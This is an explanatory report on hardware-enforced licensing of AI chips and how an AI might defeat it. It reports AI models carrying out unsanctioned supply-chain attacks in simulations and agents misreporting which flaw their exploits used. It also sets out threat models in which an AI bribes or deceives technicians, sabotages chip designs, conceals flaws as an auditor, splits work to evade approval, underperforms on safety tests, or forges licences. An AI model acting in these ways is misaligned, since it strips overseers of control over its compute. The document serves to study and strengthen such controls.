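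Because the guarantee processor is programmable, it could enforce many kinds of rules. It could cap the computation used to train a model, or require tests during training and halt the run if the model became too capable. It could encrypt a finished model so that it ran only on approved devices with particular safeguards. Bigger changes to the rules could require a larger quorum. An update could also change who approves later updates, so a quorum deceived once could lose its authority permanently.

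### One training run, from request to certificate

Suppose that a developer wants to train a model on 50,000 chips, using no more than 10^26 operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run will last about 58 days. Petrie and Aarne describe separate procedures for forming a cluster, checking its work and counting its operations. Combined with a signed approval, they could work like this:

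1. **Request.** The developer submits hashes of the program and data, a list of the chips, a map of which chips will exchange data, and the limit on operations. The signers approve this description by signing it.
2. **Clean start.** The chips switch off for long enough to clear their memories, so that the developer cannot bring in a partly trained model. Each guarantee processor then sets its count of operations to zero.
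3. **Forming the cluster.** Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the chips on its approved list. It creates a new key to encrypt its outgoing data and shares that key only with those chips. Any other chip would receive data that it could not read.
4. **Training.** The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending the result to another chip. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations, and stops the chip if the answers differ or the work departs from the approved description.
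5. **Completion.** When training ends or reaches 10^26 operations, the guarantee processors stop the run. They sign a certificate stating what ran and how much computation it used, and release the model in encrypted form to approved devices.

If each chip kept only a running total, some operations could be counted twice. Suppose that chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that has contributed. It sends this list with its data, and when it receives another list, it keeps the higher count for each chip. The list needs about 28 bytes per chip, so it would take up only 1.4 megabytes in this run.

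A full record of the work would be far bigger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would generate roughly 10 kilobytes of declarations a second. Over the 58 days, 50,000 chips would generate about 2,500 terabytes, and the guarantee processors would have to divide the record among themselves to check it.

The random checks are good at finding large deceptions. If 1 per cent of the declared calculations were false, 500 random checks would find at least one of them 99.3 per cent of the time. If only one in a million were false, 500 checks would miss them all 99.95 per cent of the time. A developer could hardly hide a second training run this way, but an AI trying to make a small change to the model might succeed.

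A developer could also exceed the limit in stages by disguising the results of an earlier run as training data from outside the cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor certify the data as human-made, or that the device accept only data that has existed for some time. With a three-month delay, combining ten runs of 10^26 operations would take about two and a half years. Both remedies are awkward for developers who train models on text written by other models, since that text is not human-made and may be only minutes old.

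### The trouble with signing each job

Scher and Thiergart call this kind of control "workload approval". A verifier, such as a regulator or treaty body, approves each job in advance, and the chips run it only with the verifier's signature. In November 2024 they thought it was two to five years away, or between now and late 2029. They also raised the objection that the verifier may not be able to judge a job without substantial access to the developer's algorithms.

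The objection is serious because a hash identifies a program without describing it. A verifier who sees only the hash can make sure that the developer runs the program it submitted, but has to take the developer's word for what the program does. To check this, the verifier must read the program or test it. Algorithms and model weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a verifier who held those of every company would be an obvious target for theft, including by AIs.

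Even full access may not be enough. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI chips, which mostly perform simple operations on large blocks of numbers. They would avoid the problem by checking operations as they happen. The signers would then be approving a set of rules and relying on the guarantee processor to apply them, without knowing in advance what the job would do.

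### Checking a job without taking its secrets

Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except while an approved program is using it, can help protect the developer's secrets. The developer supplies the model, the verifier supplies a test, and the hardware releases only the result, perhaps "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but they expect that attackers could break the existing versions. The method also depends on the verifier knowing what to test for.

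Baker and colleagues also describe "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that the verifier supplies and guards while the developer controls what information leaves them. The verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of a training run and checks that the results match. A developer might cheat by writing "training" code that copies in weights prepared earlier and hidden in the data. Starting from random weights and shuffling the data makes this much harder, but the data can't be shuffled when the model generates it during training.

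Cryptography might remove the need to trust anyone's computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation followed a rule without revealing anything else about it. But producing the proof takes far more work than the computation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that such proofs are too inefficient for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review published in November 2026, lists seven problems researchers must solve to make them practical, from finding suitable number formats to securing data as it crosses the network.

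An AI inspector could read the code and report only its verdict. Petrie and Aarne suggest running one on the developer's premises, so the developer can be confident it is not leaking secrets. They also suggest saving records of past jobs for better inspectors to re-examine later. This might deter a company that feared being found out, but it would do less to deter an AI that expected to be beyond punishment by then. If a very capable AI wrote the job under review, a weaker inspector might miss something, and a stronger one would itself need to be inspected.

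Physical measurements require the least access. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip during training, inference and other work, including training hidden in work declared as ordinary use of a model. These methods are meant to detect what kind of work a chip is doing, but they reveal little about the purpose of that work. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise training by making it less efficient, perhaps at a 20 per cent higher cost.

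These methods could reduce how much a verifier has to see, and several of them together would be harder to fool than any one. For now, the most reliable substitute is probably inspectors who live on site, read the code and have limited contact with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart suggest this for when the technology is not ready, though it requires considerable trust from the developer.

### Approved work with a dangerous result

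Even if the hardware proves that the approved program ran on the approved model with the approved inputs, people would still not know whether the model's output was safe. A model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, which nobody can read as an engineer reads a program. Petrie and colleagues accept that many safety properties are not yet defined precisely enough for a device to check. The guarantee processor could run safety tests, but they say that designing tests a model cannot be trained to underperform on is a very difficult open problem.

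The same is true of honesty. If an agent submits a plan for approval, a certificate can prove that the agent's model wrote the plan and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the plan gives the model's real reasons or includes every outcome the model predicts.

The signers might let a named model use 1,000 chips for two weeks to look for ways of training medical-imaging systems with less computation. At the speed assumed above, the job would use about 5 × 10^23 operations, or half a per cent of a 10^26 limit. The model might then write a 30-page report on a new training method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of ten, for general-purpose AI as well as medical imaging. The report would in effect be the design for a more capable successor.

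The certificate for this job would be correct in every detail. Neither a rule against releasing model weights nor a limit on outgoing data would stop the report, because it contains no weights and is no longer than the signers expected. The report also weakens the limit on training compute, since a run of 10^26 operations could now produce a model that would previously have needed 10^27.

The hardware could still give people two chances to intervene. It could keep the report encrypted until someone had read it and agreed to its release, and require a new signature before anyone trained the successor. Both chances depend on the signers recognising what the design would do, and the second also depends on the successor needing licensed chips. The signers would be more likely to recognise the danger if they treated all research into AI training as high-risk, whatever its stated purpose, and lowered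 the limit on operations whenever methods improved.

An AI could make recognition harder by dividing a project into jobs that each looked harmless. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar problem with systems made of several models. Each model might stay within the limits while exchanging short messages with the others, so that together they formed a more capable system. The guarantee processors could not easily detect this, because the messages could look like ordinary questions and answers. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report what each model is for and having regulators look for suspicious patterns across many runs, so detection would again depend on human judgement.

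### Which approvals are feasible?

The technology is less mature for narrower approvals, as the table shows.

| What people approve | What the hardware could confirm | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | How much a chip has computed | Possible with engineering work on existing chips, but not yet secure against determined attackers |
| Cluster size | Which chips can exchange data quickly | Possible now with restricted cabling, cameras and inspections; limits built into the chips need research |
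| A named workload | That the approved program ran on the approved data | Limited records possible now; reliable enforcement needs research |
| A named model | That the chip ran this model and no other | Limited records possible now; reliable enforcement needs research |
| A single action by an agent | That a command came from a given model and has a signature | No published design |
| A safe result or an honest plan | Nothing conclusive | Beyond any hardware |

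The "limited records" come from software that uses the security features of existing chips to document how a model was trained or an output was produced. Baker and colleagues note that a simple version is already publicly available. It can show what a cooperative developer ran, but as Petrie and Aarne point out, it does not stop the developer from running something else. This is a serious gap for human control of AI, since the AI may have strong reasons not to cooperate.

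Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a $10 million to $100 million project could develop a working flexHEG system. They thought it could be deployed in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing data centres, but would otherwise have to wait for new generations of chips. They planned to start with an enclosure that shows tampering, because one that could destroy the chip before a nation state broke in would take longer to develop.

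Until such systems exist, cluster limits and chip time are the most practical things to license, but they are also the least informative. A sensible regime would make up for this by having people inspect the largest training runs directly. Approval of single actions is worth developing for the few commands that an ordinary computer system can already identify as critical, such as large payments or changes to the signing system. Even for these commands, the hardware could only hold each one until someone decided whether to allow it.

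## Could an AI defeat the protections built into the chip?

Hardware can hold a job or command for approval only if the AI cannot bypass the hardware. How hard it is to bypass depends mainly on what the AI can access. An AI that can only send data has to find a flaw in the hardware or software that processes the data. An AI with an accomplice in the data centre could tamper with the chip itself. An AI that helped design the chip could weaken its protections before anyone switched it on.

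### Remote access

AI models are already very good at finding mistakes in software. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs Android phones, supercomputers and much of cloud computing. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws that would each let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The model also wrote a patch for each flaw, and the whole run cost about $1.2 million.

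With OpenAI's upcoming AI model, finding a flaw in the Linux kernel and building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, cost roughly $1,280. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. AI agents chose about 7 per cent of it to examine and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers counted ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they consulted. An earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had developed only 24 such exploits, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*.

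OpenAI also tried a hardened kernel with fewer features open to attack. In 112 hours, the system produced 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Hardening reduced the number of ways to break in, but each exploit cost only slightly more than on the ordinary kernel.

Long use and a good reputation are weak evidence that an AI could not defeat a protection. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it, models from Google and Anthropic each found a critical flaw dating from April 2008 in firmware that many manufacturers use to start their servers.

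Models can also combine flaws to take over a whole network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest test network in every run they completed. The network imitates a company doing sensitive research, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Until April, no model had completed even AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

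The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating AISI's result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the newest models could perhaps take over some British company networks on their own, and he expected openly available models to match them during 2027.

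A licence check in firmware would be exposed to the same kind of search. The Linux search found about one flaw for every 3,000 lines examined. The rate may be different for firmware, but if it were the same, a licence check of 10,000 lines would contain about three flaws, and an AI would need to find only one that it could reach.

A separate processor is not automatically safer. A CNN report carried by Scripps News in October 2026 described how the security firm Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform, after which the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute. It required certain security settings to be off and access to a network connected to one of the small processors that help run or manage servers. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.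 Two independent experts found the research credible. A guarantee processor would have similar power over an AI chip, and an AI that took over the processor would gain that power.

The security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design give a remote attacker much less to exploit than the Linux kernel does. The kernel has to handle files, network traffic, requests from programs and data from many kinds of device, any of which may contain something its programmers did not foresee. A security block reads only licences. It has no user accounts to take over and no room for new programs, and no message can rewrite it. It is also small enough for a team of engineers to study every gate in the circuit that checks signatures.

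The drawback is that nobody can repair a security block either, so a flaw in one would remain until someone replaced the chip. By contrast, Linux maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws when OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis.

A security block also has to share the chip with the AI's own computation, which could interfere with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists a series of attacks on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a hardware feature meant to protect programs even from the machine's owner. Some of these attacks extracted secrets from the processor's behaviour, while others caused the processor to make errors. The designers of a security block would have to show that no program on the same chip could disturb the block, however unusual the program's use of power and memory.

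If the chip's protections held, an AI that could attack only through software would probably do better to target the computers that issue the licences. Those computers receive requests, apply rules and communicate with data centres, so they need far more software than the chip's security block does.

### Physical access through people or robots

An AI could get physical access to the chip by paying, deceiving or threatening a technician, who might never learn that an AI was involved. A sufficiently skilful robot could do the work instead. The AI could give either of them expert instructions, so they would need manual skill and access to the building more than knowledge of chips.

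Some attacks on current hardware are cheap. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeated security features from Intel and AMD with equipment costing less than $1,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the same features. An attacker could run AI workloads without the protections attestation is supposed to guarantee. Other researchers had recently broken older systems in a similar way.

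Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, so Intel does not promise to stop them. AMD took the same position. This is defensible for a product sold to cloud companies, whose customers mostly worry about hackers and whose buildings have guards. But it is poorly suited to a system meant to control an AI, because the AI may have recruited a guard who can physically reach the chips.

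TEE.fail would weaken some licensing designs more than others, because it steals secret keys. A guarantee processor signs certificates with a private key, and anyone who stole it could certify work that broke the rules. The firmware design is also exposed, because it relies on attestation to show that a chip has used up its old licences. But a security block contains only the signers' public key, which is no use to a thief. An accomplice would have to alter the blocks to free the chip from licensing.

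Disabling the blocks one by one would take a long time. Suppose an AI wanted to free 1,000 chips, each with 1,000 blocks, and an accomplice or robot could disable one block a minute without damaging anything else. The work would take almost two years without a break. It would take far less time if the attacker found a way to disable all the blocks on a chip at once.

Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get round protections built into AI chips until research makes substantial progress. Their review and Ansari's survey identify several obstacles to confidence in these chips:

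- Governments may not trust the companies that design and make the chips, any of which could add a backdoor, a hidden way past the protections.
- Comparing a scan of a finished chip with its design, to look for hidden changes, is still a research problem.
- Leading AI chips would need to adopt openly published security designs that many outsiders have examined, and engineers still have to develop some of these.
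- If researchers break a cryptographic method built into the hardware, owners may have to replace the chip.
- Many of the proposed protections have never faced a determined attacker, and some do not exist yet.

### Tamper-resistant or tamper-evident?

A tamper-resistant chip should withstand attacks up to some level of skill and expense, while a tamper-evident chip may be breached but will show that someone has interfered with it.

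Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI and compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Inspectors count nuclear material, visit sites and review surveillance footage. They cannot physically prevent a country from diverting uranium, but the country has to expect to be caught and face consequences. Tamper evidence is also much easier to achieve than preventing tampering.

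The comparison is weaker when the adversary is an AI that expects to be beyond punishment before the next inspection. If inspections took place every 30 days, tampering would go unnoticed for 15 days on average. In that time, GPT-6.2 Astra could have repeated its median attack on AISI's network more than 20 times. By the time the tampering was discovered, withholding licences might no longer work, because a chip that no longer needs them will keep running until someone cuts the power.

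Tamper evidence could still deter the AI's accomplices. However much the AI has to gain, a technician may refuse a bribe if the seal on the machine will show who opened it. The seal won't deter a technician who believes the work is a legitimate repair, so data centres should require a second person to confirm any order to open a sealed machine.

A continuous alarm would be better than periodic inspections. Each enclosure could send a signed message every few minutes to show that it was intact, and erase its signing key if anyone broke in, which would stop the messages. As with licences, a missing message would lead to a shutdown, with guards cutting the power to that part of the building. The guards would have to work independently of the data centre's computers, or the AI could cancel the alarm.

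The most forceful response to tampering is for the chip to destroy itself, but Tegmark and Omohundro point out that attackers could exploit this. Someone who learned how to trigger it could destroy a hospital's computers or threaten a whole country's data centres. Cutting the power promptly seems safer for most sites, though self-destruction may be worth the risk where guards could not reach the chips quickly.

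### Influence over design and manufacture

An AI that helps design a chip could leave a weakness in its protection. The weakness might look like an ordinary mistake to a reviewer, and the factory would copy it into every chip. Engineers describe a chip in a specialised programming language, and software turns the description into a layout for billions of transistors. AI can write this code as it writes other software. It could make chips cheaper and better, so competition would make it hard for a manufacturer to do without it.

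AISI has tested models for related behaviour in software, and reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with something the target will later accept from a trusted source. The simulations do not show that a model would sabotage a chip, but a manufacturer should not assume that AI models working as its engineers will attempt only what it asks.

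A corrupt factory employee, or an AI that had taken over the factory's computers, could also secretly alter the layout after the designers had approved it. Inspectors could look for changes by scanning finished chips and comparing them with the design, once researchers have found a reliable way to do so. But the rarer the altered chips are, the more chips inspectors would need to scan. If the factory altered 10,000 chips in a batch of a million, scanning about 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it altered only 100, which may be enough to run a powerful model if they are well connected to each other, inspectors would need to scan about 30,000 for the same chance.

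Scanning cannot find a weakness in the original design, because the finished chip will match the design exactly, so auditors would have to study the design itself. The security block is small enough for people to check, but they also need to know that nothing elsewhere on the chip can bypass it. The whole chip is too complex to check by hand, so the auditors would need help from software, and the most capable software for the job is likely to be AI.

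An AI auditor might make the same mistakes as the AI designer, especially if both came from the same developer. It might also deliberately conceal a flaw. Even an honest model's account of its own work needs checking. In an early version of OpenAI's Linux project, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned, so OpenAI added an independent check.

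Chip auditors could use models from several developers, together with older verification tools that follow fixed rules. They could also plant flaws in the design to measure how many each model found. This would be a fair test of ability but a weaker test of honesty, because a model that recognised the planted flaws could report all of them and leave out a real one.

Supply chains also fail through carelessness. In 2024, the security company Binarly revealed that manufacturers had used a test key to protect the start-up process of some computers. The firmware supplier had labelled the key "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace it. TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue* names ten that apparently had not, including Dell, HP, Intel and Lenovo. The problem affected more than 800 products and had lasted 12 years. An attacker with the key could approve malicious start-up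 software on any of them. An AI looking for such a weakness would not have needed to sabotage the supply chain.

### A thousand blocks with one flaw

Thousands of security blocks protect a chip well only if defeating one does not make the others easier to defeat. Suppose a chip has 1,000 such independent blocks, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of defeating each one. The chance of defeating them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, so the blocks would together make a strong barrier even though each is almost useless alone.

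Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that all the blocks have a flaw in common, and that anyone who finds it can defeat them all. The attacker's overall chance becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00004), or just over 5 per cent. Adding more blocks hardly changes it:

| Number of blocks | Chance that all fail, with no shared flaw | Chance that all fail, with a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
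| 10 | 90 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 5 per cent |

The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true one. It could easily be higher for blocks that use the same circuit to check signatures. A shared flaw would also affect every other chip with the same design, so an AI that could exploit it remotely could defeat the protections on a million chips as easily as on one.

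The calculation also favours the defenders by assuming that an attacker has to defeat every block. If a chip could still do useful work with ten of its 1,000 blocks intact and refusing to perform their functions, the attacker's chance of success without any shared flaw would rise from 0.004 per cent to about 58 per cent. Each block therefore has to control something that every useful program needs.

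Shared flaws are common in the firmware that starts computers. Binarly's *Attacking (pre)EFI Ecosystem*, which discusses research from 2021, estimates that a hardware maker typically writes only 5 to 7 per cent of this code and gets the rest from other companies. A fix usually took six to eight months to pass through the supply chain, and sometimes more than a year. Some organisations never updated their firmware. The flaw from 2008 was in code that many manufacturers share, and TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* says it could take months to secure most servers.

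Using different designs would reduce the risk. Suppose two teams each designed one set of blocks, the chip needed both sets to work, and each set had a 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaws were independent, an attacker would have a 0.25 per cent chance of being able to exploit both sets. But the teams might use the same factory or AI model, and even a 1 per cent chance that this gave both designs the same fatal flaw would raise the total to about 1.25 per cent. Different designs also cost more to build and audit.

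Methods that do not rely on the chip are less likely to fail along with it. Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate ways to check what data centres are doing: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors for things like power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last five would not make a chip stop, but a power meter could still show that a supposedly idle data centre was busy even if a chip's security block had a flaw.

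### AI on the defenders' side

The models that find flaws can also help fix them. OpenAI reported the Linux flaws to the maintainers along with patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with the security firm Trail of Bits in which AI searches widely used free software for flaws and human experts review the findings before maintainers receive them.

Chip designers have an advantage over the maintainers of Linux because they can search for flaws before anyone else has the product. A security block is also tiny. If designers spent as much examining a 9,000-gate checking circuit as OpenAI spent examining Linux, that would come to about $135 per gate. They could repeat the search with several models and send the design to the factory only when none found anything new.

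The defenders' advantage shrinks after manufacture, because attackers can use newer models to look for flaws, while defenders cannot change circuits they have already made. The search can also show only that today's models found no flaws, which is weak evidence that a much more capable AI would find none.

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want mathematical proof that the security block follows its rules. One such rule is that the block must never increase its allowance without a valid licence. They argue that, because a computer has a finite number of possible states, either a proof exists that the block follows this rule in every state it can reach, or some sequence of events breaks it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence. Engineers cannot rule it out by testing because there are far too many possible nonces to try, but a proof can cover all of them.

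Proofs also offer a way to use an AI without trusting it. Checking a proof is a simple mechanical task, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line program that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal system covering much of mathematics. A correct checker rejects any false proof, even one written by a superintelligence. People could therefore let an AI design the circuit and write the proof, as long as they decided what the proof had to show and kept the AI away from the checker.

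This is a strong argument for proving the logic of security blocks. Programmers have already proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, although Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as "gargantuan". A security block's circuit is a more modest target, and AI has become much better at mathematics since they wrote in 2023. A proof would also prevent many shared flaws, since a rule proved for one block's logic holds for every identical copy. If 3 of the 5 percentage points in the earlier example came from mistakes in the logic, proof could reduce the risk of a shared flaw to about 2 per cent.

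The other two points would be harder to remove, because a proof applies to a mathematical model of the chip. The model might assume that every wire carries a clear 0 or 1, that each gate switches on time, and that the factory followed the design. An attacker with physical access can try to make one of these assumptions false. If the attacker succeeds, the proof would still be correct for the model but would no longer apply to the chip. A more detailed model could include voltage, temperature and radiation, but it would still leave something out.

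Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this work is unfinished. The research challenges they list include measuring how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical model and working out how that affects its behaviour. They would also like proof that a device will detect every physically possible attack. They suggest sensors for temperature, radiation, acceleration and other conditions, with exact rules for when the device should raise an alarm or erase its secrets. The device could then check some of the assumptions, although the sensors would also need to be trustworthy.

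The claim that a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible therefore holds for the mathematical model of the chip, but may not hold for the physical chip. For an AI with only remote access, the difference between the two may be small, since it can affect the chip only through the programs it runs and the messages it sends. Engineers could test a wide range of both and leave generous safety margins. An AI with skilled helpers or control of the factory has many more ways to make the chip differ from the model, and a superintelligence might understand the chip's physics better than the people who wrote the model.

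Even if the chip matched the model perfectly, its security would still depend on nobody being able to produce a valid signature without the private key. The proof would show only that a block rejects licences without valid signatures.

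## Would the signatures withstand an AI that is strong at mathematics?

A broken signature scheme would be the worst failure for hardware licensing. An AI that could work out the signers' private key from their public key could write a valid licence for every chip that trusts that key, without touching a chip or deceiving anyone. The nonce would not help, because the AI could sign each new one. Thousands of security blocks on each chip would not help either if they all used the same public key.

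The signers might not notice the forged licences. A chip with forged licences behaves exactly like a properly licensed one, and the AI could keep sending the signers requests to avoid suspicion. If they became suspicious anyway and stopped signing, the chip would keep running on forged licences. The AI could start working out the private key as soon as the public key was known, on any computer, and would have to succeed only once. Giving each batch of chips its own key would help only if each key took a lot of effort to break.

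Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used scheme based on points on a curve, where a simple rule combines any two points to give a third. The signers choose a secret number of up to 78 digits, the private key, and add a fixed starting point to itself that many times to reach another point, the public key. A computer can calculate the public key in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling. Recovering the private key from the public key is called the discrete logarithm problem, and on a typical 256-bit curve the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about ten trillion years.

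An AI would therefore need a mathematical shortcut. Mathematicians know one for quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, but nobody has yet built one large enough to use it. Nobody has proved that a shortcut for ordinary computers is impossible.

### What AI found in 2026

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes two attacks found by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a NIST standard and had survived two years of expert review. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. For a small version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor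 of about 67 million. The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert on lattices and gave mostly practical advice.

The attack affected no system in use. Larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would have restored the lost security. But longer keys would have spoiled HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Its designers, who had known of the attack since June, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum.

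The other attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on only seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but the attacker would have to choose 2^105 messages and obtain their encrypted forms, which nobody could do. The full cipher remains unbroken. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

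The result on HAWK is more worrying for licensing. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that it came from using known tools more thoroughly and required no fundamentally new mathematics. Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up better because their designers deliberately make them messy. Public-key cryptography needs problems with a convenient structure, and people have found only a handful. Too few people have studied even the older problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

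On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a way for quantum computers to solve certain very large lattice problems faster than any earlier method. The same kind of problem underlies ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA, two US standards for public-key cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. At the sizes used in practice, the new method is much slower than the best existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

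The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack "falls far short" of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, said even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to attack the weakest versions, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

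The review group expected the attack to improve soon. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes schemes such as ML-DSA efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called the threat significant. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true if the weakness is serious but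 still hard to exploit, though ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents them as a disagreement. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and "valid", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. They are keeping their methods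 secret. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to suspend this research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms, so the public does not know whether ECDSA is one of them. The recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which replaces elliptic curves and RSA (an older public-key method) but leaves AES in use. That advice makes most sense if the weaknesses are in elliptic curves, RSA or something similar.

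Even a weakness in ECDSA might not let anyone use the chips without authorization. If it reduced the work of an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^110, a billion fast computers would still need about 40 million years. But a chip designer cannot assume that a weakness would be so mild, or that the next model would find nothing worse, so it would be unwise to build a new licensing system on ECDSA alone.

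### Fixed in silicon or open to change?

The NSA also warns in its advisory that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", and that buyers who neglect post-quantum protection may have to replace the hardware, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). This warning applies directly to licensed chips.

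Petrie's main design rules out updates so that an AI cannot tamper with the public key, but this also prevents repairs if an attack weakens the signature scheme, as happened to HAWK in July. HAWK's signatures take up 555 bytes, less than a quarter of the size of ML-DSA's, according to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. A chip designer short of space might reasonably have chosen it in early 2026. After the attack, the designer would have needed to double the key size, which is impossible on finished chips. Replacing them all could take years, and until then the authorities would have to guard the chips and be ready to cut their power. The NSA similarly advises organisations to isolate and monitor systems they cannot upgrade, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

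The NSA wants new equipment to have enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms, MeriTalk reports. But before a chip accepts a new algorithm, it must check that the installer is authorized, normally by verifying another signature. If that signature used the broken scheme, an AI could install its own key before the signers installed theirs. If it used a stronger scheme, the chip's security would depend on that scheme, and the designers might as well use it for licences too. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* makes a related point about power grids and telephone networks, whose engineers can often replace a device's software but have less freedom to change how the device checks which software to accept.

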